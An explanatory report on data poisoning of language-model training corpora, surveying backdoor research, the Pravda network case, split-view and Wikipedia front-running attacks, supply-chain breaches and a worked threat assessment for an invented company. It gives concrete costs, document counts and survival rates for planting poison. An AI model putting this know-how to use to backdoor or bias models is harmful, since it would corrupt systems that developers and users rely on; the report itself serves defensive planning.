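# Who could poison the large text collections used to train AI, and how to plan against them

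## What a threat assessment of training data asks

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are vulnerable to it because their developers collect most of the training text from web pages, encyclopaedias, public software code and licensed archives, and the people who run or edit those sources can change the text. A developer who wants to protect a model needs a threat assessment, which is a judgement about who could do harm through the text, who would want to, and what to do about it.

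### From web page to model

A language model learns by predicting text. Training software feeds it a passage, compares its guess for the next token with the actual one, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to improve its next guess slightly. A token is a word or part of a word. A short, common word is usually one token, while a rare word is split into several. Developers measure their text collections, or corpora, in tokens. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on a mid-sized model, gives a total of 20.7 trillion.

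The first step in collecting training text is crawling, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves copies of web pages. Many developers leave this to Common Crawl, a public web archive. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of an American think tank, reports that Common Crawl publishes a monthly release of roughly two billion items. Technical details can affect what the archive contains. DFRLab checked several archived pages from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public-relations firms that circulates state media under other names. It found no article text in any of them, because the sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run.

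Next, software extracts the running text from each page, discarding menus and page code, and then filters it. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* describes a pipeline that blocked known malicious web domains, kept only documents that a classifier confidently labeled as English or Chinese, applied rules against repetitive or poor text, and ran a further classifier for sensitive content. The pipeline then removed near-duplicates and kept only the documents that two specially trained language models graded as high quality.

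*FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing web data, describes existing Common Crawl pipelines as different in detail but "largely homogeneous" in their core design. An attacker who learns what passes one pipeline has therefore probably learned something about the others. Apart from the list of blocked domains, the filters mostly measure how a text reads, so they may not catch a false page that is well written.

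The surviving text goes into pretraining, the long phase in which the model picks up language and general knowledge. Later stages use smaller, more carefully chosen sets. The proportions are public for at least one family of models, because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data for every stage. They drew a pretraining mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion. They then used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, followed by another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the size of the model, to teach it to handle long documents. The last stages were fine-tuning on sample answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for good answers. The pretraining mix repeats some documents, chosen partly for quality, so a model could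 train more than once on a planted page that scores well.

Each document counts for more in the later training sets because they contain fewer documents. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, judges these sets easier to influence for this reason. That is true for someone who already has access, such as a contractor who writes the sample answers. Most outsiders don't have that access, but anyone with a website has a chance of getting text into a crawl.

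### What poisoning can do to a model

*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2024), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, lists several routes into crawled data. An attacker can break into a website, trick someone into giving up a password, redirect the developer's traffic during a download, or publish new pages and wait for the crawler. Publishing new pages requires no intrusion and looks like ordinary web activity. Only the intention separates poisoning from ordinary bad data, such as false medical claims by a blogger who sincerely believes them.

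An attacker may want one of three kinds of effect. One is a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model learns from poisoned data and shows only when given a particular input, the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models on a corpus that included poisoned documents. Each of these began with ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The trained models wrote normally until a prompt contained the phrase, and then they produced gibberish. Adding 250 such documents was enough for models of up to 13 billion parameters (weights). A model with a backdoor can pass a routine test because the test does not contain the trigger.

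Belief manipulation needs no trigger. Suppose somebody publishes thousands of pages claiming that a vaccine causes infertility, hoping the next generation of models will present the claim as one side of an open question. Any user who asks about the vaccine may get an answer shaped by those pages. That makes the shift easier to notice than a backdoor, but it is harder to prove that anyone caused it, since honest text also favors one side or another.

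General degradation means making the model worse at everything, for instance by filling the corpus with scrambled text. This looks like the least promising aim for an outsider. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, cites work on indiscriminate attacks against deep neural networks in which the attacker controlled almost the entire training set. A developer would also notice the damage in the first round of tests. The gibberish attack that Souly and colleagues call "denial of service" is a backdoor, not general degradation, because the model's ordinary performance does not suffer.

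### Text that a chatbot only looks up

Many chatbots also consult documents while they answer. Alt and colleagues describe the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection for passages relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. The model need not have been trained on those documents, so someone who plants a false page where the search will find it can influence answers as soon as the search index includes the page.

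The remedy also differs. DFRLab points out that an operator can block an offending site when the model is answering, but blocking the site does not remove text that has already shaped the weights. DFRLab adds that only full retraining helps at that stage, which is a stronger claim than the experiments support. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, but they could not explain why some versions lasted longer than others.

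Reports about state actors often confuse the two routes, training data and the data a chatbot retrieves. The best-known case is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and similar sources. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its title but quotes a NewsGuard sentence about "the retrieved data of artificial intelligence chatbots". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* also treats the network as a threat to training datasets, with models repeating its propaganda "in perpetuity" unless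 developers exclude it. NewsGuard is partly to blame for the confusion, since its report allowed for both routes.

A later audit shows why the distinction matters. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to four chatbots linked to search engines, using four separate instances of each chatbot in both Manchester and Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) referred to a Pravda site, almost always in reply to a question about a narrow claim that mainstream outlets had not covered. They attribute these results mostly to "data voids", subjects on which searches find little reliable text, and find little sign of "grooming", the deliberate flooding of the web to influence models.

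Alyukov and colleagues' explanation is convincing for retrieval but weaker for training, because counting the links in a chatbot's answers cannot show whether the same pages also changed its weights. They also concede that somebody may create a data void on purpose, in which case creating the void is itself the manipulation.

There is less evidence on the training side. DFRLab counted 37 Pravda articles in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 English-language ones a year later. It could not test whether any model had absorbed them, because the model it used for such tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cut-off of December 2023 and most of the Pravda text is newer. Developers may also filter out archived pages before training.

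Readers of such reports can do a simple check using dates. If a chatbot repeats a story that first appeared after its training ended, it got the story from a search or from the user's question, not from the training corpus. However, Hershkovitz observes that documents a system retrieves today may later be used to train it further, which would make a planted page part of the training data.

### Assumed attackers and real ones

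Most experimental knowledge of poisoning comes from machine-learning papers, which usually set out a "threat model" near the beginning. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, divide this into what the attacker knows, what the attacker can alter and what the attacker wants to achieve. Souly and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who can modify a fixed number of training examples in any way and who needs the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. This assumption lets them measure what follows if such an attacker exists, which they did in their main experiment by training 72 models. Whether anyone could place those examples is a separate question. For the public web, they rely on earlier research that found it feasible, and for fine-tuning data they write that the practical side is "less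 well studied".

A threat assessment tests the assumption that someone could and would poison the data. The assessor asks whether a real person or organisation has the money, skill and time, can reach a source that this developer uses, would gain enough to bother, and could conceal what they did for as long as they need to. An actor who fails on any of these points for one source is not a threat through that source, but may be a threat through another.

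Researchers have complained for years that work on attacks assumes too powerful an attacker. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* includes a section on "unrealistic threat models" and calls for assumptions less favourable to the attacker. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI in industry and concluded that research is "too generous" to attackers, because companies often restrict access to their training data and many papers assume control over a larger share of it than an outsider could get. They also found that all six attacks they examined, including poisoning, remain relevant in practice. Their result applies only partly to language models, because a company that trains on the open web cannot keep outsiders away from its data as a company that trains on its own records can.

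An assessment can also overstate the threat. Hershkovitz calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" in his summary, but his chapter on training pipelines describes attacks on the training stages of deployed language models as "largely theoretical". The first statement is defensible as a claim about what is possible and the second as a claim about what has been observed, but someone who reads only the summary will misjudge how much has been observed. Any assessment should also include his point that an attack that works 95% of the time in the laboratory may still fail in the field if investigators can trace it, if the next model update removes it, or if it never influences a decision the attacker cares about.

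### The order of work

Larkmoor, a company invented for this example, trains a language model on one billion documents averaging about 1,000 tokens each, or about one trillion tokens in total. After filtering, its corpus consists of 970 million crawled web pages (97%), 20 million code files (2%), 9 million licensed news and journal articles (0.9%) and 1 million encyclopaedia articles (0.1%). This is a small corpus by present standards, roughly a sixth the size of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix.

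Larkmoor's security team starts by listing its sources and who can change each one. "Web crawl" is too coarse an entry because it covers both newspapers with editors and abandoned sites that nobody watches. The list is largely guesswork unless developers record which data came from which source and which version of the model used them, as Alt and colleagues advise.

The team then estimates how many documents would have to reach the corpus to produce a given effect, and how many an attacker would have to plant for that many to survive the filters. The team can rate the actors, from a lone vandal to a state service, only after making these estimates, because whether an actor is capable depends on what the attack requires. A hobbyist could plant a few hundred web pages but is unlikely to have the access needed to alter a publisher's archive before delivery.

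The team next considers the attacker's incentive. Grosse and colleagues assume that attackers act only when the benefit exceeds the cost, which is a sensible rule for a criminal. It is harder to apply to an activist or a government, whose benefit does not come in money, so the team has to use judgement. The team then examines the traces, which are any records that could reveal the manipulation or identify who did it. The expectation of being caught will deter some actors who could carry out an attack, but not all of them.

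The last step is protection, for which Grosse and colleagues give a rule that can be written as a formula. A defence is worth buying if it costs less than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of the attack and *L* is the loss it would cause. If Larkmoor put the yearly probability of a certain attack at 2% and the loss at $10 million, the expected loss would be $200,000 a year, and a measure that removed the whole risk for $150,000 would pay for itself. Any estimate of *p* is weak, because no one has a reliable figure for how often people try to poison a training corpus, and most of the work before this step is meant to improve that estimate.

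## Who can change each outside source

To estimate *p*, Larkmoor's team first asks who may lawfully change the text of each source on its list and who could do so only by breaking in. It also asks how long a change must stay in place before someone copies it, and who might notice in the meantime.

Every method that Alt and colleagues list for the German security agency, except publishing new pages, involves a crime in most countries. The methods differ in who could notice them. Every visitor to a hacked page sees the altered text, so the owner may soon hear of it. An intruder with a stolen password has the same rights as the account holder, and the changes look like the account holder's own work. Redirecting a developer's download leaves the original page unchanged and sends a false copy only to the developer, so nobody outside the company has any reason to suspect it.

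The agency's list does not mention buying a web address that its previous owner has given up, which is lawful and often cheap.

### Open web pages

The owner of a website can change any page on it at any time without telling anyone. Employees with editing rights can too, and on many sites readers can add text in comments. Someone who has no website can set one up for the price of a domain name and hosting, so an attacker needs almost no existing access. However, the crawler still has to collect the new page, and the filters have to keep it.

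Attackers can leave a change up on their own site for years. An intruder on somebody else's site has a harder task, because the altered text has to stay there until a crawler copies it. An intruder who doesn't know when that will happen can only wait and hope that the owner doesn't notice the change first. Once the crawler has saved the page, correcting the live site does not change the saved copy.

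Few people are in a position to notice a malicious edit. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that Common Crawl has no trusted original to compare a page with and no curator who could recognise such an edit. Honest pages can also change almost without limit between visits, so a large change is not suspicious in itself.

A website can also change hands if its owner stops paying for the domain name, because anyone can then register the name and publish under it. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier research on attackers who took over lapsed domains, including those of defunct banks, to spread malware, steal data, seize the email addresses tied to the domain or show advertisements. This is a risk for developers who keep a list of trusted domains, because the name stays on the list when the owner changes.

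### Datasets published as lists of addresses

Some datasets contain only the addresses of web pages or pictures. LAION-5B, for example, is a list of five billion image addresses with captions. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and maintainers of such lists often have copyright or privacy reasons for not publishing copies. To train on the dataset, a user runs a program that visits every address and saves what it finds there.

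Years may pass between when the maintainers compile the list and when somebody downloads the images. Split-view poisoning exploits this gap. The maintainers saw harmless content at an address, but later users receive something else from it, even though the list has not changed.

Carlini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, measured how easily an attacker could poison a dataset by buying expired domains. They took ten datasets, some of faces and some of captioned images, and looked up every domain in them four times, from two data centres in both May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed to find it, then checked which expired domains a registrar was selling.

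Older datasets generally had a larger share of their images on expired domains. The share was 0.29% for LAION-2B-en, released in 2022, and 6.48% for PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released, a buyer with $1,000 could already have taken control of 0.1% of its images.

At 2023 prices, $60 a year was enough to control 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000).

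Buying a domain affects only people who download the dataset afterwards, so the researchers also checked whether anyone still did. They bought six domains from each dataset, answered every request for an image with an error message, and logged the requests. To exclude web crawlers and other visitors who were not downloading a dataset, they counted an internet address only if it requested at least 90% of the images under their control, including at least one on each of the six domains. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. They found over 800 downloads that a malicious owner could have poisoned. The paper gives the period as six months in one place and twelve in another, so the monthly rate is uncertain. The count may be too low because it misses anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses.

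The same group tested whether controlling so few images is enough to affect a model. They chose ten pictures and a false label for each, such as "apple". For each picture, they found 1,000 images in LAION-400M (about 0.00025% of the dataset) that had the false label in their captions and sat on domains they could have bought. In their own copy of the dataset, they replaced those images with the picture. A model trained on the altered copy gave the false label to 60% of the ten pictures. In a similar test, a safety filter wrongly classed about 90% of the chosen harmless pictures as unsafe.

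All of these figures are for images, and text differs in two ways. The buyer of a lapsed text domain would control everything the model reads from that page, whereas the buyer of an image domain cannot alter the caption, which is stored in the list. However, a developer who takes text from Common Crawl receives the copy that the crawler saved, even if the page has since changed. Split-view poisoning therefore threatens Larkmoor only where its own software revisits the addresses on a list.

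Carlini and colleagues assumed a "relatively unskilled, low-resource adversary" who knows nothing about the dataset beyond the published list. They left out hacked websites, pressure on website owners and tampering with unencrypted traffic. The $60 price therefore applies to an amateur who can only buy web addresses that are for sale. A better-equipped attacker could also poison content from addresses whose owners still pay for them.

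The programme committee that accepted the paper for a 2024 security conference cautioned that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. The researchers replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks. The reply matters more for a threat assessment, because an old weakness that nobody has fixed is as useful to an attacker as a new one. The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

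Maintainers have since added a hash for each image to six datasets, including LAION-400M. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the file, and it no longer matches if the file changes. The most widely used download program, img2dataset, can check these hashes, but only if users turn the check on. Many may prefer not to, because the check also discards harmless images that a website has resized or re-encoded. Of the 2.9 million images in one 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Three datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

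### Encyclopaedia snapshots

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker usually doesn't need to break in to change an article. Volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, but Wikipedia forbids crawling and instead offers developers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopaedia. A false edit gets into a snapshot only if it is live when the article is copied, but it then stays in that snapshot even after volunteers undo it on the site.

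How much Wikipedia matters depends on the corpus. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an early language model, but only 1.5% of the Pile, a later and broader collection. Collections in other languages often rely on Wikipedia more heavily than English ones do.

In front-running poisoning, the attacker edits an article shortly before the snapshot reaches it. When Carlini and colleagues studied English Wikipedia in 2022, the snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month. The software worked through the articles in a fixed order at a nearly constant speed, so the researchers could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when it would reach a given article.

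They then estimated how often a well-timed edit would succeed. An edit fails if it comes after the software has copied the article, and it also fails if an editor reverts it before the copy. The success rate is the average, over all articles, of

(1 − *r*) × *e*

where *r* is the probability that somebody reverts the edit before the software copies the article, and *e* is 1 if the edit comes in time and 0 if it comes too late. An earlier edit has a higher *r*, while a later one makes *e* zero for more of the articles. To estimate *r*, the researchers used records of reversions over 18 months, about 32% of which took more than an hour. With the best compromise between too early and too late, the average came to 6.5%.

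It is safer to read this figure as the chance that one well-timed edit to one article reaches the snapshot, although the paper presents it as the share of Wikipedia documents that an attacker could poison. An attacker who tried this on 100 articles could expect six or seven of the edits to get through, but trying it on every article would run into limits on editing speed and bans, as Carlini and colleagues concede.

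The figure is otherwise conservative. The researchers did not know exactly when the software had copied each article, so they counted an edit only if it was made before the earliest possible time and had not been reverted by the latest possible time. They also allowed only one attempt per article. For ethical reasons they made no test edits, so they based the figure entirely on records of other people's edits.

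By the same estimate, 22 of 35 other language editions are easier to poison than the English one, mainly because a smaller encyclopaedia takes less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. The median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%.

Timing matters only for an edit that somebody will revert. A plausible wrong date in an article that few people read could last for years and enter every snapshot taken in that time. The 6.5% figure does not cover such edits, because the researchers could measure reversion times only for edits that somebody had caught.

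A few Wikipedia accounts have far more power than an ordinary editor's. In an unverified forum comment, tux3 wrote that a security engineer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, accidentally set off a malicious script while using a staff account that could edit code running on every page, and the script began to spread. If this is accurate, someone who stole such an account could do much more than a volunteer editor.

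Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the front-running weakness before the paper came out. The foundation has since changed how it makes snapshots, though apparently for other reasons. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), an entry in the foundation's public task tracker, gives the aim as guaranteed service levels. In January 2026 the foundation released the new exports and stopped making mid-month snapshots, as set out in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). An attacker now has one snapshot a month to target instead of two, but a false statement that gets into a snapshot also stays in the latest version for longer.

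The new files come with checksums, which are hashes of whole files, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). If the checksums are genuine, a developer can use them to confirm that a file arrived as Wikimedia published it. Checksums can't reveal a false edit that was already in an article when Wikimedia made the file.

The engineers produce these exports using a daily updated table of every page's current version, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. Carlini and colleagues timed a different process, which copied article by article, so their 6.5% figure probably does not apply to the new files, and the true figure could be higher or lower. None of the tracker entries mentions poisoning, copying pages in random order, or allowing time for edits to be reverted.

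The old system still exists. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* page marks the older text files as deprecated, but in the January discussion an engineer wrote that there was no plan to retire the one that contains the articles. A commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise's *Snapshot API*, provides a copy on the 1st of each month and up to daily copies by arrangement. Larkmoor's list should name the exact file and date, because "Wikipedia snapshot" could mean any of these.

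### Public code

Anyone can publish a new code repository, and the maintainers of an existing one can change it freely. Outsiders can usually propose changes, but a maintainer must accept them. An attacker who wants to alter a well-known project therefore has to persuade a maintainer or steal a maintainer's access.

An attack in March 2026 on LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services, relied on this kind of theft. According to BeyondMachines' *Mercor AI Startup Hit by Supply Chain Attack via LiteLLM Compromise*, a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities, and through it stole LiteLLM's publishing token. The token works like a password for releasing new versions on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The group used it to upload two malicious versions designed to steal passwords and other credentials.

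Programmers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day, according to the security firm Snyk (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The malicious code was gone from the index within hours of its discovery, but a developer who copied the package before then would still have had the code.

TeamPCP wanted computers to run its code, and there is no sign that the group cared whether models learned from it. Someone who did want to poison a model might go unnoticed for longer, because code that steals passwords can set off alarms on the machines that run it, while a badly written example meant only as training text need not do anything. Alt and colleagues warn that a model trained on code can reproduce its security flaws.

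What an attacker can change also depends on the type of access they have. A PyPI token lets its holder release packages, but it does not give access to the repository where the programmers keep their source code. If Larkmoor collects its 20 million code files from repositories, an attacker would need a maintainer's account on the repository site to alter them.

### Dataset hubs

A dataset hub is a website where people publish datasets for others to download. For example, Wikimedia Enterprise uses the hub Kaggle to offer a version of Wikipedia in English and French that needs little further preparation. A developer who downloads this dataset relies on Wikipedia's editors, the company that prepared the files and the security of the hub.

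Whoever uploads a dataset to a hub can normally replace it with a new version. An outsider can open an account and upload their own dataset, perhaps an altered copy of a popular one, but to change somebody else's they would need that person's password or a way into the hub itself. The altered version has to stay up only until the developer downloads it. People who already have the original might notice the change if they compared the two, but most have little reason to download the same dataset twice. These points are inferred from how hubs work, which is weaker evidence than the measurements for address lists.

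Some datasets also contain material from other datasets. Carlini and colleagues found that few people downloaded the largest image lists whole. Many users instead took smaller collections such as LAION-Aesthetics, which consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. Someone who controlled an address in the large list could therefore change the images received by users who had never heard of that list. So the name of the hub, or even of the uploader, is not enough for Larkmoor to identify who could have changed the data.

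### Licensed archives and annotation suppliers

A newspaper or journal publisher can lawfully change its own archive, and often does so to correct mistakes or withdraw articles. Its staff therefore have the access that an attacker would need. An outsider can try to get a misleading article past an editor or break into the archive. In either case, the attacker's text must be in the archive when the publisher delivers it to the developer.

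Readers and journalists might notice if an intruder altered the articles on the publisher's website. They would be less likely to notice changes made only to the files prepared for delivery, because the public version would remain correct. The publisher could find the changes by comparing the two versions, but might never have a reason to.

Annotation suppliers are companies that hire people to write sample answers and judge models' answers. These contractors write training data as part of their job, so they can poison it without breaking into a system. An attacker can get the same access by applying for the job. The supplier's reviewers are most likely to notice a bad contribution, and they see the contractor's work before the developer does.

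Mercor, one of the largest of these companies by valuation, recruits experts in medicine, law and other fields, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. It was among the victims of the LiteLLM attack. Mercor told its contractors in June, in its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), that the malware had given an intruder access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and that the intruder had downloaded data.

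Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records, but Mercor did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the claim. Nolan mentions unconfirmed reports that the stolen material included datasets belonging to Mercor's customers. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

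Nolan and Mercor both describe theft, and neither reports that anyone altered training text, though it could still have been altered. Mercor wrote the notice to warn people about stolen personal information, so it had little reason to discuss the integrity of its datasets. A week was long enough to change some files if the intruder could edit them as well as read them. Only a comparison with copies made before 24 March could show whether Mercor's text was changed, and the case cannot show what happened at other suppliers.

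Mercor had installed software that TeamPCP had already compromised, so the group did not have to attack the company directly. This matters for Larkmoor too, because a supplier may check its contractors carefully and still expose its data through a program that somebody else maintains.

Some developers also train their models on ratings from their own users. Alt and colleagues warn that attackers could submit large numbers of ratings to such a developer's chatbot. Attackers would need only user accounts, although a sudden increase in similar ratings might attract attention.

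### Larkmoor's list

Larkmoor's corpus has four kinds of document, but the team needs seven entries. It splits web pages into two entries, one for pages from a public crawl and one for the smaller number that its own software downloads from a published address list. It also adds two sources that it uses only for fine-tuning and doesn't count among the one billion documents: a dataset from a hub and sample answers from an annotation supplier.

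Web pages, code and encyclopaedia articles make up 99.1% of the corpus, and an ordinary person can add text to any of these sources without breaking in. Most existing pages and repositories belong to somebody else, however, so an outsider could not necessarily change 99.1% of the documents. The table gives the minimum access an attacker would need to change or add at least one document.

| Source | Who can change it | Minimum access needed |
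|---|---|---|
| Web pages from a public crawl | Site owners and their staff, readers who can comment, anyone who starts a site or buys a lapsed domain | A domain name and hosting, or a comment box |
| Web pages downloaded from an address list | The current owner of each address, including anyone who has bought a lapsed domain | One lapsed domain that is on the list |
| Encyclopaedia snapshot | Almost any editor, and foundation staff | Permission to edit, plus good timing if volunteers would soon revert the change |
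| Public code | Maintainers of each project, and anyone who publishes a new one | A free account for new code, or a maintainer's account for an existing project |
| Dataset from a hub | The uploader, the hub's staff, and anyone who controls a source from which the uploader drew | A free account for a new dataset, or the uploader's password for an existing one |
| Licensed news and journal articles | The publisher's staff, and writers whose work it accepts | An accepted article, or a way into the publisher's systems |
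| Sample answers from an annotation supplier | Contractors and the supplier's staff | A contractor's job, or a way into the supplier's systems |

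## How much planted text an actor needs

An attacker who can change a source must also get enough text through it into the training data. For each kind of attack, Larkmoor's team wants to know how many poisoned documents a model must train on before its behaviour changes, and what fraction of planted documents survive crawling and filtering. Researchers have measured both, but in separate experiments with different kinds of poison, so the results are hard to combine.

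### The 250-document backdoor

Researchers used to describe the size of an attack as a share of the training data. Even a small share can be a lot of text. In Larkmoor's corpus, 0.1% is a billion tokens, or about a million documents of average length. If attackers needed a fixed share, a developer could make attacks harder by collecting more text.

Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They measured the gibberish backdoor by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the score by more than 50. With 250 or 500 documents, the score rose by more than 200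 at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the dataset for the largest. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but learned the backdoor just as well.

The count also decided the outcome for a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. When the same team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, it needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make the switch work over 80% of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. From their fine-tuning results, they estimated that the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows roughly as

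log log *n*

where *n* is the size of the dataset. This function hardly grows at all: with natural logarithms, it is 1.9 for 1,000 examples and 2.4 for 100,000. They caution that other formulas could fit the same results.

The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends on what they want the model to learn. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors that make an AI agent issue a hidden call to one of its tools, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000 examples.

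The choice of examples matters too. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), different sets of the same number of poisoned examples had success rates ranging from 3% to 80%. Susceptibility also doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a study of how to detect poisoned models, a backdoor that changes the sentiment of answers took hold in models of 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but not in those of 7 or 70 billion.

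Larkmoor can use 250 documents as a planning figure for a crude backdoor, such as one that makes a model output gibberish, but not for every attack. Even there the figure is an extrapolation, because the largest dataset in the experiment was about a quarter the size of Larkmoor's corpus.

### Count or share

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, give a mathematical account that suggests when the count should matter and when the share should. They did not study backdoors. They asked how much worse a model becomes at predicting clean text when a share *ε* of its training data is corrupt. In their own training runs, the damage Δ roughly followed a power law:

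Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here *C* and *a* are numbers fitted to the results, and both change with model size and training length. If the model responded smoothly to poison, *a* would normally be 2, so halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. The fitted values of *a* were not whole numbers, and Halder and his co-authors built a simplified model to explain why.

The simplified model has *P* separate quantities to learn from *D* training examples, each of which bears on only one quantity. On average, a quantity gets (1 − *ε*)*D*/*P* clean examples and *εD*/*P* poisoned ones. If *ε* is 0.1% and there are twice as many examples as quantities, each quantity has about two clean examples, and about one quantity in 500 has a poisoned one. The model learns that quantity badly because two clean examples cannot outweigh the poisoned one. With the same *ε* and 10,000 times as many examples as quantities,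 each quantity has about 10,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones, and the poison slightly shifts the model's estimate of every quantity.

When data is sparse, the number of badly learned quantities is about *εD*, the number of poisoned examples, but when data is ample, the amount each learned quantity shifts depends on *ε*, the share of examples that are poisoned.

The exponent *a* also differs between sparse and ample data. If the learner limits the influence of extreme examples as well as it can, *a* is *q*/(*q* + 2) with sparse data and 2 − 2/*q* with ample data, where a larger *q* means that extreme examples are rarer. For *q* = 2, these exponents are 0.5 and 1. An attacker who cut the share of planted text to a hundredth would then still do a tenth of the damage with sparse data, but only a hundredth with ample data.

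Halder and colleagues do not apply this to particular attacks. A trigger phrase seems to be an example of the sparse case. Hardly any honest document contains it, so adding more honest text does not change what the model learns should follow it. That would explain why Souly and colleagues found that the attack needed a constant number of planted documents.

A belief about a well-known subject, such as Boeing and Airbus, looks more like the ample case. A large corpus contains a great deal of honest text about the two companies, and each additional honest page weakens the effect of the planted ones. The share that matters is probably the planted share of text about the two companies, not of the whole corpus. A belief about a village or a small firm may be closer to the sparse case, because little honest text competes with the planted text.

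This reasoning is plausible but untested. The exact results apply only to the simplified model, and extending them to language models depends on assumptions that the paper leaves open. Its training runs also used larger shares of poisoned data than research on backdoors does, because the aim was to measure general damage.

### Getting a comment into the corpus

For the second number, the team needs an inclusion probability, which is the chance that a planted text survives crawling and filtering and reaches the final corpus. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated it for comments under web pages. They multiplied three probabilities:

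0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Researchers found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a late 2025 release of Common Crawl. In saved copies of pages with comments, they replaced the comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. After they ran software that extracts the readable text, 71.9% of the planted comments remained.

The last probability is the chance that the page then passes the filters used for Olmo 3. Rule-based filters passed 28.8% of the pages, language filters passed 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier passed 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three. The paper's introduction gives the final result as 0.15% and does not explain the difference. The difference hardly matters for planning, since other uncertainties in the estimate are much larger.

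These filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. Pages with their original comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

They point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of the documents in the Olmo 3 data, which is 0.067%. The comparison is loose because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages, while 0.067% is a share of a collection from which filters have already removed most pages. To reach 0.13%, an attacker would have to comment on every page that has a comment section.

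Several things could make the real probability lower. The experiment used no live websites, so it left out spam filters and moderators. In a separate count of comment platforms, only 23% of the pages with comments accepted them from people without an account. The pages also came from a past crawl, so the estimate leaves out the chance that the crawler never returns after the attacker posts. But 0.13% is an average over all kinds of pages, and an attacker who chose pages carefully would do better than one who picked them at random. Another developer's filters could raise or lower the figure.

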